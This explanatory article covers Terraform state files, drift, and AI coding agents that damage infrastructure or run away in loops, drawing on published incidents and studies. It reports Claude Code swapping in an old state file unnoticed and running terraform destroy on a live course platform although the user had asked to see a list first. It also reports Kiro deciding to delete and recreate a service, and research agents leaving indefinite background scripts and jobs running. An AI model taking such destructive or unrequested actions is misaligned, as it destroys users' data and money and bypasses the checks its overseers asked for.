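Suppose an engineer writes a Terraform description that lists a server called `web` and a database called `db`. The cloud provider gives each real resource its own ID, such as `i-abcd1234`, so Terraform keeps a state file that records which ID belongs to each name. Early prototypes had no state file and relied on tags, the labels that users attach to cloud resources. But *Purpose of Terraform State*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, explains that some resources don't support tags.

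The engineer then runs `terraform plan`. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first looks up the existing resources and updates its state file. It then compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed to make the real system match the description, but doesn't make them yet.

The next command, `terraform apply`, carries out the changes. By default, Terraform shows the plan and waits for approval, but users can turn off the approval step. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file.

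Terraform creates a resource that is in the configuration but not in the state file, and deletes one that is in the state file but no longer in the configuration. If either file is wrong, a correctly typed command can create or delete the wrong resources.

### A small example with the wrong state file

Suppose a company's live system consists of server S1 and database D1. An engineer moves to a new laptop and copies the description but forgets the state file. The table shows what could happen next:

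| What the state file records | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the file is missing | `terraform apply` | Terraform creates duplicates, S2 and D2, beside the live system |
| S2 and D2 | `terraform destroy` | Terraform deletes the duplicates, and the live system keeps running |
| S1 and D1, because someone has copied the old file over the new one | `terraform destroy` | Terraform deletes the live system, and the duplicates keep running |
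| S1 and D1, but an outdated description lists only the server | `terraform apply` | Terraform deletes the live database |

The second and third rows show the same command, run in the same folder, with opposite results. Terraform's check of the real resources doesn't prevent this. If the state file is empty, Terraform has no IDs to look up, so it misses the live system. If the old state file is back in place, the check correctly finds that S1 and D1 exist, and Terraform deletes them.

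By default, Terraform stores its state file in the folder where the user runs the command. HashiCorp recommends that teams instead use remote state, a shared copy that everyone's commands read. A lock on that copy can stop two people from running Terraform at the same time.

### How Claude Code deleted a course platform

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club and teaches Terraform, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He gives more detail in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

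On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. Claude Code advised him to manage it separately from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The platform's development and production versions already shared one state file.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and assumed that Terraform's state file was in online storage, but it was on his old machine. Terraform's plan therefore listed about a hundred new resources instead of the five or six he expected. He had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was wondering about the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicate resources.

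The live platform was still unharmed. Grigorev told the agent to leave production alone, show him a list of the new resources and delete only those. The agent began deleting them through the AWS command line. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. It then proposed using `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources individually. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. The command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't pause for anyone to check what it would delete.

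It deleted the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers, which spread visitors across the servers. The automatic snapshots disappeared from Grigorev's account along with the database, much as the backups at PocketOS did.

The live platform described in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) was lost because the correct state file was restored just before the agent ran `terraform destroy`. Nolan gives a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. The missing state file did start the trouble, but by itself it led only to duplicates, which the command could have removed safely. The danger of restoring the file is easy to miss because recovering it looks like progress.

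Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had a plan for the course then in progress, but without the snapshot he would have permanently lost the records of older courses.

He blames himself, and told Rootly that he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run `terraform destroy` if he had been working by hand. This seems to understate the agent's role a little, because the agent had unpacked the file itself and so had evidence that the state had changed. He had also asked to see a list before it deleted anything, and Terraform can produce one without deleting any resources.

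Grigorev has since moved the state file to AWS's storage service, so it no longer depends on one laptop. He also gave the new website its own Terraform project and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

### When the live system no longer matches its description

Even with the right state file, Terraform can cause damage if the description is out of date. Suppose a shop's website slows down during a sale, and an engineer doubles the server's memory through the AWS web console. The description still gives the old amount. If a colleague runs `terraform apply` an hour later to change something unrelated, Terraform also restores the old amount, and the site may go down.

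Engineers call this mismatch "drift". *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan et al., 2025) reports, based on interviews at a major cloud provider, that engineers often bypass Terraform during emergencies, performance tuning and troubleshooting. These changes are usually deliberate and correct, so the right response is to update the description to match.

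The researchers built an agent system called NSync to do this. It reads the cloud provider's log of requests to the control plane, which includes changes made outside Terraform. They tested it on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources each. For comparison, they gave the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a shell and ordinary tools for reading and editing files.

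| | Ordinary agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 71% | 97% |

The single-attempt results are a better guide to practical use because an engineer would have to work out which of the three attempts was correct. The researchers could tell because they already had the right answer for each case.

The ordinary agent relied heavily on the output of `terraform plan`, which was long and filled its context window. The resulting summaries left out useful details. The agent sometimes concluded that applying the old description would fix the drift. In the shop example, that would mean halving the memory during the sale. Terraform would then report that the system matched its description, so the mistake would look like a success.

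Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and current ones would probably do better, but even they may be unable to determine which version is right. An engineer could have added the extra memory as an emergency repair, or tried it and forgotten to remove it. Neither the description nor the live system records the reason, so the agent would have to find a note about it or ask.

Terraform has a refresh-only mode for changes that engineers deliberately made to the live system. It updates the state file to match without changing the system. Someone still has to update the configuration files, or the next ordinary plan will propose reversing the change.

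Drift can also begin without a manual change. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fault at the cloud provider that creates a server without its firewall rules while Terraform reports success. Faulty tools may mislead an agent looking for such a problem. For instance, a tool that tests whether a server responds might use an outdated address and report on a different machine.

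The researchers designed RIVA to check each property in two different ways before reaching a conclusion. They compared it with an ordinary single agent on a standard set of cloud faults, using the model gpt-oss-120b. In some runs, they made one of the tools return nothing. With the faulty tool, RIVA completed 50.0% of the tasks and the ordinary agent completed 27.3%. With working tools, the figures were 43.8% and 28.0%.

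These results are stronger evidence that RIVA outperforms the ordinary agent than that faulty tools are the main problem. The ordinary agent did almost equally well with and without the fault, and RIVA did better with the fault than without it, which suggests that chance had a large effect. The tasks also covered cloud faults generally and may not resemble most real cases of drift. Even so, a success rate of about half is a good reason not to let such a system repair the problems it reports.

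### How agents' infrastructure changes compare with people's

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examines 349,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or reject. These pull requests changed infrastructure descriptions in public GitHub projects between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents contributed to fewer than 100 of these a month before May 2025 and to 8,057 in May 2026.

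The researchers matched 2,645 pull requests involving agents with human pull requests from the same project and period, then checked both for six questionable design choices, such as oversized servers and the lack of a shared state file. Agents introduced at least one in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3%. The lack of a shared state file was the most common, at 7.7% for agents and 7.6% for people. The same weakness led to Grigorev's duplicates.

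By this measure, agents therefore seem to write infrastructure descriptions about as well as people do. However, their changes are longer, which makes a dangerous line easier to overlook. The median change was 302 lines when a developer submitted an agent's work and 247 when the agent was openly credited, compared with 71 for people.

Barrak and colleagues also estimate that about a quarter of agents' migrations and removals could destroy a resource that holds data. This figure is tentative because they used a language model to label the changes, and the sample used to check its labels contained only three destructive changes. Across all kinds of change, agents appear to propose destructive changes less often than people do, but that comparison relies on the same labels and is equally uncertain.

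The study covers proposals, which a person can still reject. It doesn't measure how safely agents act when they run commands on a live system, as Grigorev's agent did.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage the previous December. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

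According to the report, as summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions, and the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. Kiro's changes normally require two people to sign off, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026).

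Amazon publicly disputed the report and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also called the outage extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

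The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's reply doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The engineer's permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why anyone or anything chose to delete a working service. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but The Verge plausibly doubts that an engineer would deliberately scrap and rebuild a system to make a change, except in dire circumstances. Amazon's analysis of the outage was internal, so outsiders can't tell what the engineers had asked Kiro to do or why recovery took so long.

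The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only where it happened.

After the December outage, Amazon required peer review for production access and gave staff more training. The Decoder argues that adding these controls only after the outage fits poorly with the claim that it was simple user error. This isn't a strong argument, because a second reviewer can catch human mistakes too.

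A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that this reference was removed before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause had nothing to do with AI. Ordinary automation can also cause outages. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which was far more serious than the Kiro case and disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services.

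### When it is safe to rebuild

Replacing a faulty component is usually a good idea if the component is disposable, such as a web server that holds only a copy of the company's program and its settings. Terraform can build an identical server from a configuration file, often faster than anyone could find the fault in the old one. It has an option for replacing a degraded resource this way, and HashiCorp recommends Terraform's destroy mode for situations such as temporary development environments.

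Rebuilding a resource from its description can lose any data the description doesn't contain. The description of a database might give its name, size and software version, but not the customer records stored in it. If an agent deletes the database and rebuilds it, the new one will be empty. Engineers call resources that hold such data "stateful", a term unrelated to Terraform's state file.

While AWS looked for Grigorev's snapshot, he rebuilt the rest of his infrastructure with Terraform fairly quickly and simplified it by merging several load balancers into one. He also created a new database without trouble, but it was empty, so the platform stayed offline until AWS restored the snapshot.

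It isn't always obvious which components are disposable. A web server may store customers' photographs on its own disk because a programmer found that convenient. An encryption key can look like a minor setting, but a new key won't decrypt files encrypted with the old one. The word "environment" is especially unclear because it can mean a few disposable servers or a whole system with its databases.

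Even a disposable component needs an accurate description, because its replacement won't include emergency repairs that engineers made but didn't record. If the agent deletes the old server before building the new one, the service is down until the new one works. Building and testing the new server first avoids this, although the company pays for two servers for a while.

In an earlier study, Yang and colleagues asked four prototype agents to change the type of a virtual machine, which required destroying it and building another. Three of the agents had to save a copy of the old machine themselves, and all three failed. If an agent ignores such a failure and deletes the machine anyway, it has no copy to rebuild from. The prototypes used models from the GPT-4 generation, so newer agents would probably copy the machine more reliably.

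The fourth agent used Terraform and did better, because it only had to edit one line of the description and Terraform handled the rest. But only the plan shows that the edit will destroy the machine.

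## Why an agent fails to stop

An agent normally stops when the model writes an ordinary message instead of requesting another tool call. In an example from Anthropic, an agent fixes a login bug in four turns, each a single call to the model. It runs the failing tests in the first turn, reads the relevant files in the second, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in the fourth.

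The task doesn't limit the agent to four turns. If the first edit hadn't worked, the agent could have tried a second and a third, as most users would want. This freedom also allows a runaway loop, in which the agent or the program around it repeats model calls, tool calls or cloud operations and no effective limit stops it.

### Exits and bounds

According to Anthropic, the loop runs without limits until Claude finishes on its own, which is fine for well-defined tasks, but a request like "improve this codebase" can run long. Almost any code can be improved further, so the model has no obvious stopping point. Fortune (2026) quotes George Sivulka, founder of the AI company Hebbia, who describes agents that call themselves over and over to correct for bad instructions as "spending tokens on spending tokens". Vague requests do make it harder for a model to determine when it has finished, though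 Sivulka's estimate that only one employee in 100 can brief an agent properly sounds like a guess.

Whether an agent continues can also depend on a tool's result or an error. An agent waiting for a deployment might check its status every minute while it is "pending", and a program might retry any request that fails.

Most loops have a visible exit condition, but an effective bound ends the loop even if that condition is never met. Dreadnode's documentation for its agent-building tools describes both. A developer can stop an agent when its output contains the phrase `TASK_COMPLETE`, or after 50 model calls, 100,000 tokens, $5 or ten minutes. These limits stop the agent even if the model never writes the phrase.

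A limit can also fail to stop an agent if it covers each run but not the number of runs. Suppose a company limits a research agent to 20 turns per run and has a second model review its report. Whenever the reviewer rejects the report, the program starts the agent again. If the reviewer requires a source that doesn't exist, it will reject every version. After 50 rejections, the agent may have taken 1,000 turns without exceeding 20 in any run. If the program could start the agent only three times, the total could never exceed 60 turns.

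A limit set too low can stop an agent before it finishes its task. In Anthropic's example, a limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped the agent just before it fixed the bug.

### Unbounded loops in published code

*When Agents Do Not Stop* searched 6,549 public Python projects for loops without an effective bound. The researchers built a program called IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), which examines a project's code without running it:

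1. It extracts the actions that matter, such as calling a model, running a tool, adding to the message history or deciding whether to repeat.
2. It draws a graph of which action can lead to which. This requires knowledge of the frameworks that developers use to build agents, because a framework can create a loop that doesn't look like one in the developer's own code.
3. It looks for paths that lead back to their own start and include something costly, such as a model call, or something that keeps growing, such as the history.
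4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count.

This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model filtered out those that looked harmless, which left 74 findings for the researchers to check by hand. They confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six loops had effective bounds that the program didn't detect, such as limits in a framework's default settings.

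| Pattern | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Running tools for as long as the model requests them | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

One of the retry loops is in a project called LiteRAG. Its planner prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the response into a form the rest of the program can use. If parsing fails, the planner discards the error and prompts the model again. It also prompts again if it can parse the plan but rejects it, and the loop ends only when it accepts one.

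A developer could easily use this code for months without trouble, because random failures rarely repeat many times in a row. If one answer in ten were unreadable at random, the chance of ten consecutive failures would be one in ten billion. But failures often share a cause. If the plan is longer than the model's maximum output, every answer will be cut off, and the planner will never parse one.

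A virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes for developers to build on contains another loop. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Each attempt makes the prompt a little longer.

These findings show that the loops could run indefinitely, but not that any of them did. The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the total, which probably underestimates how common the fault is, because IAL-Scan covers only Python and eight frameworks and detects only loops that are visible in the source code. It can't detect when an agent is making a series of different but pointless calls.

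The researchers also don't estimate how many loops they missed across all 6,549 projects. They compared their results with those of two methods based on language models and found seven loops they had missed, but the comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285. The language-model filter is also somewhat unstable. In the third of three identical runs, the program found only 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

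### Loops inside Claude Code

Widely used harnesses have had the same fault. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code by including a debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). *Claude Code Source Leak* (Kao, 2026) describes a comment in that code about compaction, the summarising of long sessions. According to the comment, compaction had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in one session, wasting about 250,000 model calls a day.

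The comment apparently doesn't include a reason for the compaction failure, but Claude Code's release notes describe a possible one. In late March, Anthropic (2026) fixed a fault that occurred when a conversation had grown too long for the compaction request itself to fit. Retrying can't help in that case, because the conversation is still just as long. According to the blogger Crosley, the harness now stops trying after three failures.

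The release notes describe two related loops. In one, compaction succeeded but the prompt filled up again immediately, so the harness compacted it again. Claude Code now stops when this happens three times in a row. In the other, a failed call to the model triggered stop hooks, which are scripts that run when an agent is about to finish. The hooks sent an error back to the model, and the cycle could repeat forever.

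A fault in the harness can also make the model repeat itself. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Anthropic says this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An agent that can't see why it rejected an idea may well try it again.

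### What 400 turns cost

Long loops are expensive because each turn sends the model the whole conversation so far, as SitePoint explains. Suppose the first prompt contains *c* tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), and each turn adds *d* tokens of commands and results. The first turn sends *c* tokens, the second *c* + *d*, and the third *c* + 2*d*. Over *n* turns, the total input is:

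*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term is the starting prompt, sent *n* times. The second is the accumulated history. With a starting prompt of 10,000 tokens, growth of 2,000 per turn and 400 turns, the total is:

400 × 10,000 + 2,000 × 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 163,600,000 tokens

At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, this costs about $491, excluding the model's output, which providers charge for separately.

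| Turns | Total input | Cost at $3 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 million | $1.74 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $32.70 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $125.40 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $490.80 |

When an agent's history grows with each turn, doubling the number of turns in a long loop roughly quadruples the cost. Someone who checks the bill after 100 turns of a 400-turn loop will see an average of 33 cents per turn, but the last 200 turns cost an average of $1.83 each. If a planner instead sent the same 10,000-token prompt 400 times, the input would cost only $12 in total.

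With caching, the provider stores the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. The consultancy Zivtech estimates in *The Economics of Claude Code* that carrying 10,000 tokens through 20 turns costs $0.10 with caching and up to $1.00 without. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 400-turn loop costs about $51, ignoring any charge for storing the text. Even with caching, doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the cost.

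The discount depends on timing, because the stored text expires when a session is idle. It will keep applying to a loop that calls the model every few seconds, but a loop that retries every few hours may cost the full price each time.

With compaction, doubling the number of turns only doubles the cost. If the harness compacts the history after every 100 turns and the prompt returns to 10,000 tokens, each block of 100 turns costs $32.70. The 400 turns then cost about $131 without caching, plus roughly $2 for the summaries.

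Compaction often happens while nobody is watching. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found it in 4.4% of 5,319 Claude Code sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions. In Claude Code, 67% of these compactions came while the agent was working rather than after a message from the user, and in Codex 82.5% did.

Compaction makes long loops cheaper, but it also removes an accidental limit on them. It lets the loop in the example continue for weeks, when it would otherwise fill a context window of a million tokens after about 500 turns and probably end with an error. The summary is also lossy, as Anthropic acknowledges. It can omit fixes that have already failed, as well as a user's instructions, and the agent may then try those fixes again.

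### Agents that keep each other going

Two agents can keep talking long after they have anything useful to say, because each reply prompts the other to respond. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent named Claudius that ran a small shop in the company's office, and its manager, another agent named Seymour Cash. Employees sometimes woke up to find that the two had been chatting all night and had drifted to "eternal transcendence". One message mentions 12 hours and 47 minutes.

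The agents kept announcing that they had finished. Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation". But these announcements were only text, and the software delivered each one to the other agent as a new message to answer.

The subject of the agents' conversation may have come from the model. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, a researcher describes setting up many open-ended conversations between copies of Claude, nearly all of which turned to philosophy and gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss. Claudius and Cash used the same underlying model, so neither was likely to treat the other's messages as unusual. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting", which can make such a conversation less likely but doesn't limit its length.

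The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a startup with AI agents and joked in a group chat that their weekend hikes sounded like a company retreat in the making. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* reports that the agents posted 150 messages about possible dates and venues over the next two hours. Ratliff had set them up to respond to any incoming message, so even a request to stop would have given them another reason to reply. Futurism reports that they used up $30 of prepaid credits, and running out seems to have been the only thing that stopped them.

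Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to produce such loops. Their agents ran continuously on virtual machines, with email, a shell and accounts on the chat service Discord. The idea came from an earlier incident in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly and an owner shut one of them down. A person later turned out to have been prompting them every few messages.

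The researchers made four attempts, with mixed results:

- They asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped.
- They asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would cause another change. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced, "Setup Complete!"
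- They asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but resolved the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
- They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The nine-day exchange is less alarming than it sounds, because the agents were following an instruction that had no end, and 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents at $3 per million tokens. A more serious problem is that the instruction came from someone who didn't own the agents, while the owner would have to pay for the result. The agents also expanded the task by designing a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely.

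In a separate experiment, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no way to block incoming messages, so it couldn't have stopped replying even if the model had "decided" to.

ZenML summarises an account of a much more expensive case, in which two agents asked each other for help and clarification for 11 days, at a cost of $47,000. This case is harder to believe, and ZenML warns that the account also promotes the author's own product. At $3 per million tokens, $47,000 would pay for a 200,000-token prompt about every 12 seconds for all 11 days. That is possible, especially with a more expensive model, but the claim needs better evidence.

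### Bounds that cover the whole path

To stop loops, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing each tool call with recent ones and stopping the agent when it repeats a call with the same arguments. Applied strictly, this rule would interrupt the agent that fixed the login bug, because it ran the same tests before and after its edit. Allowing a few repetitions makes such false alarms less likely.

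The rule also misses agents that repeat themselves in different words. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" in negotiations, where the other side rejects a fluent and relevant message and the agent tries the same approach again. The wording changes each time, so a simple comparison of the messages doesn't detect the loop.

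A hard limit can stop an agent without having to judge whether it is making progress. In *POIROT* (2026), a system where agents investigate which of them caused a failure, each agent gets eight model calls. If it hasn't voted by then, the system tells it to give its final answer immediately, which produces a result, whereas simply cutting the agent off would leave the discussion unfinished.

A limit on each agent doesn't cap a run's total usage if agents can start more agents, so the budget has to cover the whole run. Docker offers such a budget for its agents. When a run crosses any of its limits, the software stops it and tells the user which one. The time limit counts only the time the agents spend working, not the time they spend waiting for the user.

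Even a budget for the whole run may not stop every process an agent has started. Ash's two scripts kept running after its turn ended, and a token budget could not have limited them because they made no model calls. Stopping them would take an operating system limit or a person who knows they are running.

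## How a runaway loop exhausts cloud resources

A runaway loop costs money in model calls, but it can do more damage through the tools it uses. Each retry of a failed deployment, for example, may start new servers, write more logs to disk and send requests to services that other people need. The loop can use up money, a machine's processor time, memory and disk space, the account's quotas, and rate limits shared with others.

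Denial of service makes a system unavailable by using up the resources it needs to run. Denial of wallet uses up a budget by running up charges on metered services. Both terms come from research on deliberate attacks, but an accidental loop can have the same effects. *When Agents Do Not Stop* lists high model costs as a possible result of 65 of its 68 confirmed loops, and denial of service to the model equally often.

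### Processor, memory and disk

Everyone who shares a machine with a runaway loop can lose service. If the loop takes up the processor, other programs slow down. If memory runs out, the operating system may stop a program to free some, and it might stop the database rather than the program that caused the shortage. If the disk fills up, any program that needs to save data can fail.

In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services. They built a tool that writes plausible requests, measures how much memory or disk each one uses, and rewrites the requests to use more. It found 36 flaws in 16 of the agents. The test machines were small, often with 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk, so a larger server would take longer to run out.

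One of these agents downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. It stops each download after 30 seconds, which allows about 300 MB, and it limits the number of turns in a session. But it never deletes the files or limits their total size, so 34 downloads of that size would fill a 10 GB disk, even if they were spread over several sessions. Luo and colleagues studied attackers, but a user with a long reading list could fill the disk by accident.

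Developers often keep files because they can't predict which ones the agent will need later. AutoGPT, one of the agents tested, now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. This is effective, but users have to copy anything they want to keep out of the folder first.

Luo and colleagues point out that one user can bring a system so close to its limit that the next user's ordinary request makes it fail. In the logs, the second user then seems to be at fault.

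The harness can also wear out a disk without any decision by the agent. In June 2026, a user reported that Codex had written about 37 TB to their drive in 21 days, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Codex has a bug that could kill your SSD*. That is about 640 TB a year, and a typical 1 TB consumer drive is rated for about 600 TB of writes over its lifetime. By default, Codex was logging its own activity at the most detailed setting. It kept adding and deleting entries, so the log file was much smaller than the amount written. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, another user complains that the log also kept filling the disk. The fault in both cases was in the harness, so a more careful model wouldn't have helped.

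### Why scaling produces a bill and a quota produces an outage

Many cloud services automatically add servers when traffic rises and remove them when it falls. Suppose an online shop has a service that resizes photographs and adds one server for every 100 requests a minute. An agent gets stuck resubmitting a failed batch and sends 5,000 requests a minute. The service grows to 50 servers because the scaling software measures how many requests arrive, not whether they are useful. At $0.50 an hour each, the servers cost $600 a day. Customers notice nothing, so the shop may not discover the problem until the bill arrives.

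A quota limits how much of a resource an account may use at once. If the shop's account has a quota of 60 servers and its website needs ten, the loop can take the other 50. When more customers arrive in the evening, the website needs an eleventh server, but the provider refuses the request. The website then slows down or fails, as may any other service on the account that needs more servers. If the shop had set a maximum of 15 servers for the photograph service, the loop would have affected only that service.

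Default quotas differ between services and regions, and providers often raise them on request, so a company has to look up its own. A high quota protects the website from the loop but allows a larger bill.

Jobs that start copies of themselves can reach a quota very quickly. Suppose an agent writes a job that starts two copies of itself, each on a new server, and then ends. The number running doubles every round:

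2 × 2 × 2 × … (ten times) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If a round takes one minute, 32 copies are running after five minutes, which could look like ordinary heavy use. Five minutes later there are 1,024. A quota of 100 servers would stop the growth in the seventh round, when the number of copies would otherwise reach 128. A rule that no job may start more than two others would not stop it, because no copy starts more than two. The limit has to apply to the total number of copies or the number of rounds.

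### How retries multiply

A rate limit restricts how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Providers often apply one limit to a whole organisation, so an agent in a loop can use up the allowance that the company's customer-support chatbot needs. The provider then refuses the chatbot's requests. If the loop calls a small public service that has no rate limit, people outside the company may lose access.

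Retries make this worse when several layers of software each retry independently. Suppose an agent's search tool makes up to four attempts to reach a company's product catalogue. For each attempt, the catalogue makes up to four requests to an inventory service, which in turn makes up to four queries to a database. If the database is down, one search by the agent produces:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries

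Each programmer chose a reasonable number of retries, but the 64 queries arrive when the database is least able to handle them and may keep it from recovering. If the inventory service were the only one to retry, the database would receive four queries.

The agent adds another layer of retries, because the model can read the error and request the search again. At 64 queries per request, ten requests would produce 640 queries. Waiting longer between attempts spreads out the load but doesn't reduce the total.

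### How old results add to the bill

Because every model call resends the session's history, one very long tool result can raise the cost of every later call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simple document search. When the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first result only, each later call in one session was 404 to 407 tokens longer. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The padding was deliberate, but a tool that returns an enormous log file would have the same effect.

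The researchers then simulated attacks in which an outside service returns oversized results and encourages the agent to request more. In the most extreme of 243 runs, the agent processed 14,293 times as much input over the whole session as in its first call. Costs rose less sharply. Attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while harmless ones cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most. This comparison is approximate because only nine harmless sessions had prices, and they used a different task.

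The number of turns seems to affect cost more than the padding does. In a separate test where every session had four turns, the simplest attack raised costs by only 25% with one provider and 31% with another. Limiting how long an agent can continue should therefore prevent much of the expense, whether the cause is an attack or a mistake.

Shortening old results also saves money, but it has to preserve the facts the agent needs. Keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than shortening or deleting it. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents with shortened histories succeeded 10 times with one provider and 11 with the other. Agents whose earlier results were deleted succeeded only twice with each provider.

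When prepaid credit runs out, everything that draws on it stops. If the owner pays by credit card with no spending cap, the services keep running and the bill grows.

### Resources that outlive the agent

Stopping an agent doesn't stop the servers it started. A cloud provider bills for a server until someone shuts it down or deletes it, whether or not anyone uses it. At $0.50 an hour, a forgotten server costs $4,380 a year. If an agent retried a deployment ten times and left one server behind each time, the servers would cost $43,800 a year, even if the agent ran for only an hour.

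Scheduled jobs and background services can also keep running, like the two scripts that Ash left behind. A scheduled job runs at set times, such as every hour, and a background service often restarts when the machine does. Agents sometimes create them in response to a harmless request for something that stays up to date.

Interrupting an agent can leave more to clean up, because the agent may have built part of a system without recording what it made. When Alexey Grigorev stopped Claude Code partway through its Terraform run, for example, he still had to find the duplicate resources it had created.

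*AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) describes an agent, offered by Amazon to startups, that scans an account for idle or "zombie" resources and generates commands to clean them up. This is useful, but someone should read the commands before running them, because a server that looks idle might process the payroll once a month or hold the only copy of some data.

### Accidents with large bills

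Few accidental cases have good sources. The best documented is from May 2026 and involves DN42, a hobbyist network whose members mostly use small, cheap servers. According to InfoQ (2026), somebody gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network. The agent chose a setup with five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, plus load balancers and other services. It then created duplicates of the whole system by repeatedly applying its template for AWS CloudFormation, an infrastructure-as-code tool.

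The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Repetition accounted for only part of the cost, because even one copy of the system was far too large for the job. The network's members may also have added to the bill, since the original account, Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, has a section on deliberately wasting the agent's AWS traffic.

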